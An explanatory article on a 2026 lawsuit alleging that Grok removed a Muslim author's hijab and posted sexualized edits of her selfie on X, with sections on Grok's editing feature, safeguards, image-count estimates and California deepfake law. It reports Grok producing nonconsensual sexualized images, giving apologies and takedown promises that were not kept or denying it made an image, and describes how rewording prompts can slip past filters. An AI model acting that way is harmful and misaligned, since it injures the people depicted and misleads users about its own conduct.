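# Al-Khatahtbeh v. xAI: the lawsuit over Grok's removal of a Muslim author's hijab

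## The photograph, the edited images and the lawsuit

*Al-Khatahtbeh v. xAI* is a civil lawsuit over AI-generated pictures of the American author Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, made without her permission. She filed it in federal court in California on November 18, 2026. She alleges that in January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot that works inside the site, to alter a photograph of her, and that Grok removed her hijab, put her in lingerie and bikinis, and posted the results publicly. She is suing the companies behind Grok and X, but not the users who made the requests.

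A hijab is a headscarf that many Muslim women wear in public to cover the hair and neck. Al-Khatahtbeh grew up in New Jersey in a family of Jordanian and Palestinian descent and spent part of her teens in Jordan. She began wearing the scarf after the family returned, as a deliberate response to hostility toward Muslims in the United States. At 17 she founded Muslim Girl, a website for young Muslim women, which CairoScene's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh on ‘The Muslim Girl’ Reckoning* describes as a living archive of Muslim identity in the digital age. She published a memoir, *Muslim Girl: A Coming of Age*, in 2016 and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in New Jersey in 2020. She was fairly well known, and the scarf was part of her public image.

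Grok is a chatbot and image generator made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has its own app and website, and an account on X (formerly Twitter), where users can mention it in a reply and get a public answer. Around New Year 2026, a user could give Grok a prompt (a written request) to alter a photograph that somebody else had posted on a public profile, and Grok would post the altered picture from its own account.

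The company has since been renamed twice. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, after a merger with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, according to Michigan Public (2026). By November it was SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Al-Khatahtbeh sued it as xAI, and most people still call it that.

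### From the selfie to the filing

Zohran Mamdani took office as New York's first Muslim mayor on January 1, 2026. Al-Khatahtbeh posted a selfie from the inauguration on X, according to the Brazilian newspaper Estadão's *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab*. She was wearing a fur coat and a hijab. The account of what happened next comes from her own 47-page complaint, which Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) describes in the most detail. No judge or jury has yet tested any of its allegations.

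She alleges that several accounts replied to her post with prompts asking Grok for sexually explicit images of her. Grok made the images and posted them in the same thread, where anyone viewing the selfie could find them. She became aware of them within a day or so, on or about January 2.

She reported the images to Grok and to X at about the same time. She says they did not come down immediately but were "just hidden from Plaintiff's view while remaining viewable to all other users." If that is right, it would have been harder for her to know which images were still up.

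On or around January 3 she reported the images to the police. By her account, they advised her on about January 12 to make her X account private, so that only followers she had approved could see her posts. This setting makes it harder for strangers to prompt Grok under a person's posts, but it has no effect on pictures that Grok has already posted from its own account. It also limits the audience of someone who writes for the public.

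According to Al-Khatahtbeh, more of the images had disappeared from view by March 20, but some were still public. The next date in the reported chronology is the filing, eight months later, so it is unclear from that chronology whether any of the images were still on X when she sued.

Al-Khatahtbeh says some of the images show her in bikinis and some in lingerie. She says one version removes both her hijab and the outfit she was wearing, and others have a racial slur and a derogatory word written on her forehead. The writing is not obviously sexual, which suggests that at least some of the people sending prompts wanted to insult her as a member of a group, whatever else they wanted.

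Her lawyers make a similar argument about the scarf, writing that its removal "was not incidental to the sexualization" and targeted her religious presentation and identity. The argument leaves it somewhat unclear who intended to target her religion. A user who asks Grok to remove a woman's hijab presumably knows what it is and why she wears it. It is much less clear that one can attribute that intent to Grok, or to a company whose staff had probably never seen the photograph.

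Al-Khatahtbeh has said the experience felt like having the scarf ripped off her in person. She is comparing the edit to a physical attack, which helps explain why she treats the missing scarf as an injury in its own right, alongside the lingerie.

Other Muslim women had apparently been treated the same way. Early in 2026 the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a civil rights organization, demanded that Musk block Grok from making sexually explicit images of women and children, and condemned its alleged use to "unveil" prominent Muslim women. CAIR also claimed, without offering evidence, that Grok's makers had trained it on sources hostile to Islam. Al-Khatahtbeh's account does not depend on that claim, since she says users asked for the edits and Grok made them. When she sued, CAIR and its New Jersey chapter welcomed the case. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized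 their view that removing a woman's hijab in this way violates her dignity, bodily autonomy and religious freedom.

Estadão reported that nobody had sued xAI over the removal of a hijab before. This may well be true, but no one keeps a register of such suits, so it is safer to call hers the first to reach the news. Hers is not the first suit over Grok's sexualized images, of which there were about 3 million by one estimate that she cites. Newsday reported that Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, had already sued in New York over pictures that included her in a bikini. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes a class action, a suit on behalf of many people, whose anonymous lead plaintiff gives an account very close to Al-Khatahtbeh's. She says she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and woke the next day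 to find that Grok had turned it into a bikini picture and posted it on X. Five days after Al-Khatahtbeh filed, Barmann (2026) reported in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon had sued as well.

### The parties and the seven claims

The case is number 5:26-cv-14072 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Al-Khatahtbeh is suing three xAI companies (X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC and X.AI Holdings LLC) and X Corp., the company behind the social network X. She includes X Corp. because, she alleges, it built Grok into X as a feature of its own product. Hillary Nappi, of the firm AWK Survivor Advocate Attorneys, represents her.

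A complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit, sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations, her legal claims and what she wants from the court. Al-Khatahtbeh wants money, including up to $250,000 per violation under a California statute, and a permanent injunction, a court order that would, among other things, require the companies to delete the images. Estadão reported the $250,000 as if it were the total.

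She makes seven claims:

1. Intentional distribution of nonconsensual sexual images. The companies deliberately put out sexually explicit pictures of her without her consent, which section 1708.86 of California's Civil Code lets a person sue over even when the pictures are digital fakes.
2. Strict liability for design defect. Grok's design was unsafe, and those who supply an unsafe product must pay for the harm it does, however careful they were.
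3. Strict liability for marketing defect and failure to warn. The companies offered Grok to the public without adequate warning of a danger that they knew about or could have known about.
4. Negligence in design, development and operation. The companies did not take the care that a reasonable company would have taken in building and running Grok.
5. Negligent undertaking. Anyone who takes on a task that protects other people has to carry it out with reasonable care, and the companies did not.
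6. Negligence, with recovery of damages for emotional distress. The companies' carelessness caused her serious distress, and California law can compensate that even where there is no physical injury.
7. Intentional infliction of emotional distress. The companies behaved outrageously, and either meant to cause her severe distress or did not care whether they did.

These claims overlap a good deal, which is normal because American courts let a plaintiff plead several theories of the same events, so that if one fails the others can go on. The theories require quite different proof. To win on intentional infliction of emotional distress, Al-Khatahtbeh has to prove the companies' state of mind, which is hard when an automated system answered strangers' prompts without an employee looking at each one. For design defect, she would not have to prove state of mind or carelessness. But she would first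 have to persuade the court that Grok is a "product" under product liability law, and judges have not always accepted this about software.

### Where the case stands

So far there is only the complaint. xAI had not commented when Estadão wrote about the suit on November 19, and by the end of the month no news outlet seems to have reported a response from any of the four defendants. Little can be concluded from this, because their deadline to respond had not passed. Federal rules give a defendant 21 days after formal delivery of the complaint, or roughly 60 if the defendant agrees to waive it. Even if Al-Khatahtbeh had delivered hers on the day she filed, the companies would have had until December 9.

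Defendants often respond to a lawsuit with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to throw out some or all of the claims. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. If Al-Khatahtbeh survives such a motion, she will have shown that the law may allow a suit like hers, but she will not yet have proved anything about what Grok posted in January.

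The parties may first dispute where the case should be heard. The 5 at the start of the case number marks the court's San José division, and xAI is already trying to move another case from there to Texas. In that case, four people are suing over sexualized images that they say Grok generated of them, and xAI wants the judge to halt the case while it seeks the transfer, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. St. Clair has faced both a countersuit and a possible transfer of her case to Texas. She told Fortune (2026) that X's terms of service do not apply to her claim because she is suing over images made of her, not over her own use of the platform.

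The closest guide to how xAI might defend itself is a British case. Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, is suing in London over sexualized images that users made of her with Grok, and the company denied liability in a written defense dated October 29. According to Claims Journal, it argues among other things that it did not determine what the users' prompts contained. Asato is suing under English privacy and data protection law, and none of Al-Khatahtbeh's seven claims is, so the company may well argue differently in California. But it will probably raise the point about prompts again.

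Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers state in the complaint that she has never created an account with Grok or any other xAI product and never agreed to xAI's terms. They seem to have expected an argument about terms of service. She did have an account on X, though, and X Corp. is one of the defendants.

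## How Grok edited photographs on X, and how often

In early January 2026, an X user could alter a stranger's photograph with a single public reply that tagged @Grok and described the change. Grok's image model used the photograph and the prompt to generate an altered version, which the Grok account posted as another reply.

X had also just added a button that did much the same thing. A user hovered over a photograph, clicked an "Edit image" icon, typed the change into a box and had the result in seconds, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). On a phone a long press was enough, and the edits appeared as replies, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The person who posted the original got no notification and could not opt out. A costume performer said that neither posting a refusal of consent nor blocking Grok worked, according to The Star's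 *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

People mostly used Grok under other people's posts. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These percentages cover every use of the account, including ordinary questions. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image.

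### From the photograph to the edited picture

xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes an image model called Aurora. It calls the model "autoregressive", which means that Aurora builds a picture one token at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. A token is a small unit of text or image. xAI trained Aurora on billions of examples from the internet and said that it could edit pictures supplied by users. The model may have changed by January 2026, but any model that edits on request takes a photograph and a written instruction and produces a new picture.

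When Grok removed a hijab, it redrew that part of the picture to fit the prompt. The photograph held no information about the hair under the scarf, so the model made up plausible hair. The same goes for a body under a fur coat. A viewer who comes across the result in a thread may not know that these details are invented.

### Where a safeguard can act

A company has several chances to stop such a picture, and they are not equally good at stopping the removal of a hijab.

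The earliest safeguard is the choice of training data. If a company leaves out sexual pictures, its model will probably draw naked bodies badly. But this does little to stop the model from putting people in bikinis, which appear in ordinary holiday photographs, and nothing to stop it from removing headscarves, because no company would train an image model without pictures of women's hair.

A company can also train the model to refuse certain requests. ChatGPT refused to put real people in sexualized clothing when Bloomberg tested it that January, The Star reported. Grok was much more compliant. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that simple requests were enough to get sexualized pictures from it.

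The prompt filter is a separate check on the request before the model acts on it. It seems the best place to catch the removal of a hijab, since the user generally has to ask for it, though users may be able to word their requests to avoid detection. Around New Year, two strangers altered a photograph of a 23-year-old student. One asked Grok to put her in a bikini, and the other asked it to replace the bikini with dental floss. A filter for the names of skimpy garments would catch the first prompt but might well miss the second. Similarly, a user can ask for "long wavy hair" without mentioning a scarf. The filter also has to work in many languages, since Bouchaud found people tagging Grok in Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese as well as English.

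An output classifier is a program that checks a finished picture and blocks it if it falls in a forbidden category. The technology was available. Bouchaud used one of Google's smaller AI models to sort 20,000 of Grok's pictures by whether the people in them wore "minimal attire", and a manual check of 100 pictures gave the same proportions. But such a classifier would let through a picture of a woman with bare hair and ordinary clothes, because nothing in it looks wrong. It would have to compare the picture with the original to detect that a hijab had been removed.

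Once Grok has posted a picture, the remaining safeguard is removal after a report. The student and her friends reported the images of her and heard nothing. When she reported a different post by one of the two users, X told her it had found no violation. Other people complained to Grok directly, and it often replied with an apology and a promise to take the images down, but many stayed up. X checks for known abusive images by their digital fingerprints, according to AI Forensics, but a picture Grok has just generated has no fingerprint on file. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, gave platforms until May 2026 to set up the required removal process.

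Al-Khatahtbeh alleges failures at most of these points. As Bot Mutiny reports, she says xAI did not filter sexual content from its training data, did not filter prompts or outputs, and had no process for removing reported images within 48 hours. She also says it did no red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful or unwanted output from a system before its public release. These allegations are hard to judge from outside, because anyone could see the pictures Grok posted but not which checks they had passed.

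*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that in the first days of January the Grok account posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." This apparent admission is weak evidence of what xAI knew unless an employee wrote or approved it, because Grok writes its own replies and chatbots often apologize when people complain to them.

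### How the feature changed

Reports disagree about when Grok's image tools became available on X, partly because X released them in stages. xAI launched Aurora on X on December 9, 2024, promised it to all users within a week and said that picture editing would follow soon. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s X Rolls Out ‘Photorealistic’ AI Image Generator to All Users* (2024) reported the wider release two days later. Virginia's attorney general says Grok opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), but that date seems a year too late for generation. The clearest change in December 2025 was the edit button, which Musk promoted on Christmas Day with a video of a user adding two children to a photograph of a couple.

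People were using Grok to undress women well before the button existed. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technology behind nonconsensual images, cites a May 2025 article from the news site 404 Media headlined "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X". Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that assesses media for children, dates the use of the @grok account for sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) to summer 2025. According to AI Forensics, xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok's own website that August. If these dates are right, xAI had at least seven months of public warning before anyone edited Al-Khatahtbeh's selfie, which should help the claims in her lawsuit that depend on what the company knew or should have known.

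On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Al-Khatahtbeh found the images of her within the first three days of this surge.

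X restricted image requests to the Grok account twice in January. On January 8 or 9, it began allowing only paying subscribers to make them. Until then the feature had been free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone ask the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates this second restriction to January 14, and AI Forensics dates the announcement to January 15.

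The limits, or something else xAI did around then, had a large effect. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half of those AI Forensics collected from late December to under 10 percent by January 13 and 14. Much of the fall seems to have come before X announced the second limit. AI Forensics takes the fall as a sign that X had added some safeguards, though a smaller pool of users may account for part of it. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still drew women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. It is unclear whether a rule about revealing clothing would have stopped a prompt that asked only for the removal of a hijab.

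Neither limit applied to Grok's own app and website. Users could still make sexual images there in private, and they did not need a subscription to generate pictures in the app. AI Forensics found that Grok could still produce sexualized images of individuals on January 20. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that non-paying users could make such pictures in the app and post them on X. That differs from her own case, in which she says the Grok account posted the picture.

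The attorney general of Washington, D.C. and 34 other attorneys general demanded that X let all users control whether Grok could edit their content (D.C. Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*). Users later noticed a switch for this in the iPhone app's upload menu, which neither X nor xAI had announced (AInauten, *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*). In April X launched a Grok-powered editor for people composing their own posts. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* describes the old method, tagging Grok under anyone's post, in the past tense, so X seems to have removed or at least restricted it by then.

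### Estimates of scale

The estimate of 3 million images that Al-Khatahtbeh cites comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. She also cites hourly counts by Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes. The New York Times made a lower estimate. Oh's later counts appeared in Tenbarge's WIRED article, *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*. All dates below fall between December 25, 2025 and mid-January 2026.

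| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Dec 29 to Jan 8 | Random sample of 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| The New York Times | Dec 31 to Jan 8 | 525,000 from Jan 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women, identified by two AI models with some manual checks | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
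| Oh | 24 hours, Jan 5 to 6 | Images posted by the Grok account | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Oh | Jan 7 | Not stated | Sexualized images | Over 7,700 an hour |
| Oh | After the subscriber limit | Not stated | "Harmful" images, including undressing and added nudity | More than 1,500 an hour |
| Bouchaud | Dec 25 to Jan 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53%, with no estimate of the total |

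The CCDH and Times estimates differ by 1.2 million images. CCDH's two extra days explain little of the gap, since its total for images of every kind is only about 200,000 higher. Most of the gap comes from what each counted. CCDH included men, unlike the Times. In Bouchaud's sample, 81 percent of the pictures with minimal attire showed women. If the same was true of CCDH's sample, leaving out the men would lower its figure from 65 percent to about 53 percent. The rest of the difference is probably due to strictness, since CCDH counted anyone in swimwear and the Times described its estimate as conservative.

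Sampling error has little effect on the main CCDH figure, because a random sample of 20,000 images estimates a share to within about one percentage point. It has more effect on CCDH's estimate that 23,338 of the images appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that this estimate is based on 101 images in the sample. With so few, sampling error alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

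Oh's counts are harder to reconcile with the others. The Times's estimate averages about 8,300 sexualized images an hour and CCDH's about 11,400, both well above Oh's 6,700. Yet Oh calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized, a higher share than anyone else found. If that share applies to the same 24 hours as the 6,700 figure, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total, compared with an average of more than 20,000 in the Times's data. Grok may have posted fewer images than usual on January 5 and 6, but it seems more likely that Oh's collection missed many.

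Her figures are probably better for comparisons than for totals. The drop from 7,700 an hour to 1,500 suggests that the subscriber limit cut the rate by about 80 percent, assuming that "sexualized" and "harmful" mean roughly the same thing. In her 24-hour count, the other five leading websites for AI undressing averaged 79 new images an hour.

All of these definitions depend on what is visible in a picture, regardless of consent, so the totals could include people who asked for bikini pictures of themselves, as Musk did. The counts would probably not include a picture in which Grok removed a woman's hijab but left her otherwise dressed.

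### WIRED's review of religious and cultural clothing

WIRED reviewed 500 images that Grok generated between January 6 and 9. Tenbarge reports that in about 5 percent of them, Grok had followed a user's prompt to remove a woman's religious or cultural clothing or add such clothing.

Five percent of 500 is 25 images. If WIRED picked the 500 at random from everything Grok made in those four days, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share is about 3.4 to 7.3 percent, using Wilson's formula, which suits small percentages. But Tenbarge does not say how WIRED picked them. If the reporters started from threads that people were complaining about, the 5 percent figure could be much too high, and the confidence interval does not account for that.

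The 5 percent includes both adding and removing clothes, among them saris, burqas, Japanese school uniforms and long-sleeved bathing suits in the style of the early 1900s. Saris and modest Islamic dress were the most common, but Tenbarge gives no breakdown, so hijab removals could be most of the 25 or only a few. Taking 5 percent of the Times's 4.4 million, which is 220,000, therefore wouldn't give a sound estimate of how many Muslim women had their hijabs removed.

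An X account with more than 180,000 followers replied to a picture of three women in hijabs and abayas (long, loose robes) by asking Grok to remove the hijabs and dress the women for a New Year's party. Grok gave them wavy brunette hair and partly see-through sequined dresses, and the picture got more than 700,000 views. Users also had Grok remove the hijabs of well-known women who post pictures of themselves wearing them.

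CAIR, which was already calling on Musk to stop the "unveiling" of Muslim women, told WIRED that the trend came from hostility to Muslims, to their religion and to causes that many of them support, including freedom for Palestinians. It appears to be the only Muslim organization whose response the press reported at the time. Its explanation fits the man who used Grok to alter the three women's appearance. He boasted that Grok "makes Muslim women look normal" and often posted about Muslim men abusing women. The explanation fits the edits involving saris and school uniforms less well. Some of the users who requested those edits may have had a sexual interest in the clothing and no view about any religion.

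X did not respond to WIRED's questions about the images of Muslim women, and xAI replied with an automated message: "Legacy Media Lies." Some of the accounts sharing Grok's sexualized images had been suspended by then, but many of the posts involving religious clothing were still up several days later.

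## What California's law on sexual deepfakes covers

Al-Khatahtbeh brings her first claim under section 1708.86 of California's Civil Code, which lets people sue over fake sexual pictures of themselves. This is the only one of her seven claims with a fixed scale of damages, so a lot of money may depend on it. But the section covers only pictures that show certain body parts or sexual acts, and several of the images she describes probably show neither.

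California passed the first version of the law in 2019. The Daily Journal's *Assembly Bill 621 strengthening protections against deepfake pornography* explains that privacy claims had often not covered fake pornography because it was synthetic. For example, the neighboring section 1708.85 lets people sue over a photograph that exposes their intimate body parts if they reasonably expected the photograph to stay private, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Deepfake pornography* (2025). This is hard to apply to a computer-generated body.

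### What a plaintiff has to prove

The current text of section 1708.86, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), gives the right to sue to a "depicted individual", a human being whom the material portrays. The definition mistakenly refers to "sexually explicit material", a phrase that the amended section no longer defines. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes the depicted individual as someone portrayed "as a result of digitization", which is surely what the legislature meant.

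A plaintiff does not have to live in California, but xAI may still dispute whether California law applies to Al-Khatahtbeh, whose known ties are to New Jersey. The lead plaintiff in the class action over Grok's images, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), lives in South Carolina and relies on California law. Her lawyers allege that the xAI employees primarily responsible for Grok work in California, and Al-Khatahtbeh could make the same argument.

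The picture must be "digitized sexually explicit material", meaning that it shows the person nude or in sexual conduct and that someone created or substantially altered it through "digitization". Bot Mutiny reports that Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint describes the section in roughly these terms. The law defines "digitization" much more narrowly than editing a picture with software. It means realistically depicting another person's nude body parts, or computer-generated ones, as the plaintiff's own, or depicting her in sexual conduct that never took place.

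The legislature defined "nude" as having visible genitals, pubic area or anus, or, for a female past puberty, a visible nipple or areola. "Sexual conduct" means masturbation, intercourse, penetration with an object, ejaculation directly onto the person, or sadomasochistic abuse. Both definitions use "means" rather than "includes", and courts generally treat a list introduced by "means" as complete.

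A defendant is liable for creating such material and intentionally disclosing it, or for intentionally disclosing material that someone else created. In both cases the defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, that the person depicted did not consent. A defendant is also liable for knowingly facilitating or recklessly helping with either act. Al-Khatahtbeh could rely on this provision if the companies persuade the court that users created the pictures. A user who makes a fake nude in Grok's app and shows it to nobody has not broken this particular law, because creating the material is not enough without disclosing it.

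Under the law, to disclose material is to publish it, make it available or distribute it to the public. Consent is a signed agreement in plain language that describes the material and the work in which it will appear. The person who signs can usually withdraw consent within three business days. Nobody could give this kind of consent in an exchange of public replies.

The law makes exceptions for reporting crimes, law enforcement and legal proceedings. It also exempts matters of legitimate public concern, works of political or newsworthy value, and commentary or criticism protected by the state or federal constitution. The companies might invoke one of these exceptions, since Al-Khatahtbeh once ran for Congress and took the selfie at a mayor's inauguration. But material is not newsworthy solely because it depicts a public figure, and a fake picture of her in lingerie would provide no information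 about the inauguration. Labeling a picture as fake is not a defense. The law also exempts conduct protected by Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, so the companies can still argue that users supplied the content.

### What Assembly Bill 621 changed

The governor signed Assembly Bill 621, which rewrote the section, on October 13, 2025. Because it was not an urgency bill, it would ordinarily have taken effect on January 1, 2026. The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) reported on January 17 that the law had taken effect "just two weeks ago", which is roughly consistent with that date.

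The new version applies to every image Al-Khatahtbeh is suing over, because users could not have edited her selfie before she took it on January 1. Someone whose photograph Grok edited in the last week of December would have to rely on the old version, at least for what happened before the new year.

| | Until December 31, 2025 | From January 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | An "audiovisual work" showing the person "performing in the nude" or in sexual conduct | A "visual or audiovisual work", including an image, showing the person nude or in sexual conduct |
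| Disclosing what someone else created | Liable if the defendant knew there was no consent | Also liable if the defendant reasonably should have known |
| Helping others | No specific provision | Liable for knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding |
| Statutory damages | $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 with malice | $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 with malice |
| Public prosecutors | No specific right to sue under the section | May seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice |

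The difference in the first row could have mattered a great deal, because under the old wording xAI could have argued that a still picture is not an audiovisual work. The legislature's summary of the bill mentions no change to the meaning of "nude".

The bill's supporters mainly had in mind websites and apps that exist to digitally undress people. The bill's sponsor, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu, had sued a group of them in August 2024. Under the new version, a court must presume that the operator of a "deepfake pornography service" knew the person depicted did not consent, unless the operator can produce that person's written consent. The presumption applies only to a service whose primary purpose is to create such material, and Grok does many other things.

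Al-Khatahtbeh will probably have to prove what the companies knew without the presumption. Her lawyers could argue that Grok's picture replies on X are a separate service, and cite the high share of sexualized pictures among them in early January. This seems unlikely to work, because what users did with a feature for a couple of weeks is weak evidence of its purpose.

### Four kinds of image

The section plainly does not cover a picture in which Grok removed the hijab and changed nothing else, because hair, ears and neck are not on the list. Her lawyers could argue that nudity should depend on what a person keeps covered, so that showing the hair of a woman who always covers it in public is a way of undressing her. That may well describe the injury accurately, but a judge would have little room to add to the list, because California's statute defines nudity by anatomy and, unlike some laws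 abroad, does not mention religious dress. The missing scarf could still affect the damages if the same picture also shows nudity, because she could then claim for the distress it caused her.

An image of someone in an ordinary bikini also falls outside the section, because the bikini covers the listed parts of the body. Here her lawyers can at least appeal to the law's purpose. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the problem as the use of editing tools to show people "in various states of undress", which fits an image edited to replace a woman's coat with a bikini. But courts look to a law's purpose mainly when its wording is unclear, and this wording is fairly clear. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also described its target more narrowly, as websites that create "fake nude images of real people".

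The lawyers in the *Doe* case may have read the section the same way. Their lead plaintiff sued over a bikini picture three weeks after the new version took effect, but none of her eleven claims was under section 1708.86. The lawyers may have had other reasons for leaving it out, such as wanting claims that would work for a nationwide class.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, seems to take a broader view. According to The Mendocino Voice, he wrote to xAI on January 16 that Grok was placing clothed women and children in "suggestive and sexually explicit scenarios", and that this violated the deepfake law and others. But his letter is weak support for the idea that the law covers bikini pictures, because he was writing about Grok's pictures in general, and some of those were far more explicit.

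Some bikini pictures would qualify, because a picture that shows any of the listed parts is covered even if the garment is called a bikini. If the bikini is very small, the parties could dispute where the "pubic area" begins. The *Doe* complaint quotes press reports that users went on to ask for transparent bikinis, bikinis made of dental floss, and poses that made women's genitals visible. It also mentions pictures with white liquid on women's faces. These might count as sexual conduct, but a defendant could argue that liquid alone does not show ejaculation "directly onto" the person. Al-Khatahtbeh's reported allegations don't mention anything of this kind.

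Lingerie is a harder case because some of it is see-through. A picture of opaque lingerie is legally no different from one of a bikini. But a nipple that shows through lace is "visible" in the ordinary sense of the word, and the legislature did not say that it has to be bare. xAI's best reply would be that section 1708.85 expressly covers body parts "visible through less than fully opaque clothing", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Pornographic internet websites* (2026) notes. The legislature evidently knew how to mention see-through clothing and did not do so in section 1708.86. xAI could add that nobody would describe a woman in lingerie as "in the nude".

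Al-Khatahtbeh seems to have the stronger argument. Section 1708.85 uses "visible" for what shows through thin cloth, which suggests the word can mean the same in the section next to it. Since the legislature defined "nude", the everyday meaning should count for less. A court would still have to look at each picture to see what shows through the fabric.

The section does not cover a racial slur written on the face if that is the only change, because a slur is neither nudity nor a sexual act. Her lawyers might call it "sadomasochistic abuse", which the section does not define. That argument would have some force if the picture also showed her undressed and in a submissive pose, since humiliation is part of some sadomasochistic practice, but almost none if Grok only added a word to her forehead in a picture of her wearing a fur coat.

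The most important picture may be the one in which, she alleges, Grok removed both her hijab and her original outfit. The section clearly covers that picture if it realistically shows her naked. If Grok gave her other clothes, whether the section applies depends on the clothes. Her complaint says that users asked for "sexually explicit" images and that Grok posted what they requested, but this does not establish what the pictures showed.

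### What the companies knew about consent

If at least one picture qualifies, Al-Khatahtbeh must still show that the companies knew, or reasonably should have known, that she had not consented. Probably no employee saw the pictures before Grok posted them. Grok had some information relevant to her consent, because it was answering prompts from other accounts under her post. But the section applies to a "person", meaning a human being or a legal entity, and Grok is neither. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, but it is much less clear that a company knows whatever passes through its software.

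So Al-Khatahtbeh would do better to argue about what the companies should have known. The definition of consent helps her a lot because it requires a signed agreement. Users could prompt Grok without supplying one, so xAI had strong reason to expect that hardly anyone in the edited photographs had consented. Bouchaud's finding that people mostly used Grok under other people's posts supports this.

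xAI could answer that the section is about the consent of the particular person depicted, and that being aware of misuse in general is not the same as knowing about one picture. This is a good answer to the charge that it actually knew. It is a weaker answer to the charge that it should have known, because xAI offered a tool for editing strangers' photographs with no check on whether they agreed.

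The *Doe* complaint contains other allegations that Al-Khatahtbeh could use. In July 2025 a senior employee wrote that xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team. The next month another employee advertised that Grok's spicy mode "can do nudity", and a reporter got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. The complaint also quotes a published xAI instruction that gave Grok "no restrictions on adult sexual content" except for any specified outside the policy section of its instructions. The instruction is about sexual content in general and does not mention real people. Together, the allegations would still make it hard for xAI to claim that it could not have foreseen pictures like these.

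The disclosure must also be intentional. xAI presumably intended the Grok account to post the pictures Grok generated, but nobody there seems to have chosen to post these particular pictures. The court may have to decide whether that general intention is enough.

Al-Khatahtbeh reported the pictures to X after Grok had posted them, so her reports cannot show what the companies knew when the pictures went up, but they matter for the weeks that followed. Since "disclose" includes making something available, she can argue that leaving a picture up after she reported it was an intentional disclosure with knowledge. If she identified the picture and said that she had not agreed to it, her report gave the companies very clear notice.

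Her reports may not have given every defendant the same knowledge. Because X Corp. and the xAI companies are separate legal entities, she might have to show that a report to X reached xAI. Her report to Grok may have reached nobody. When the plaintiff in *Doe* complained to Grok, it replied that it had not made the picture and could not edit images, but apologized. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, notes that such chatbot replies are unreliable. Even so, a court might not let a company ignore complaints made through its own product.

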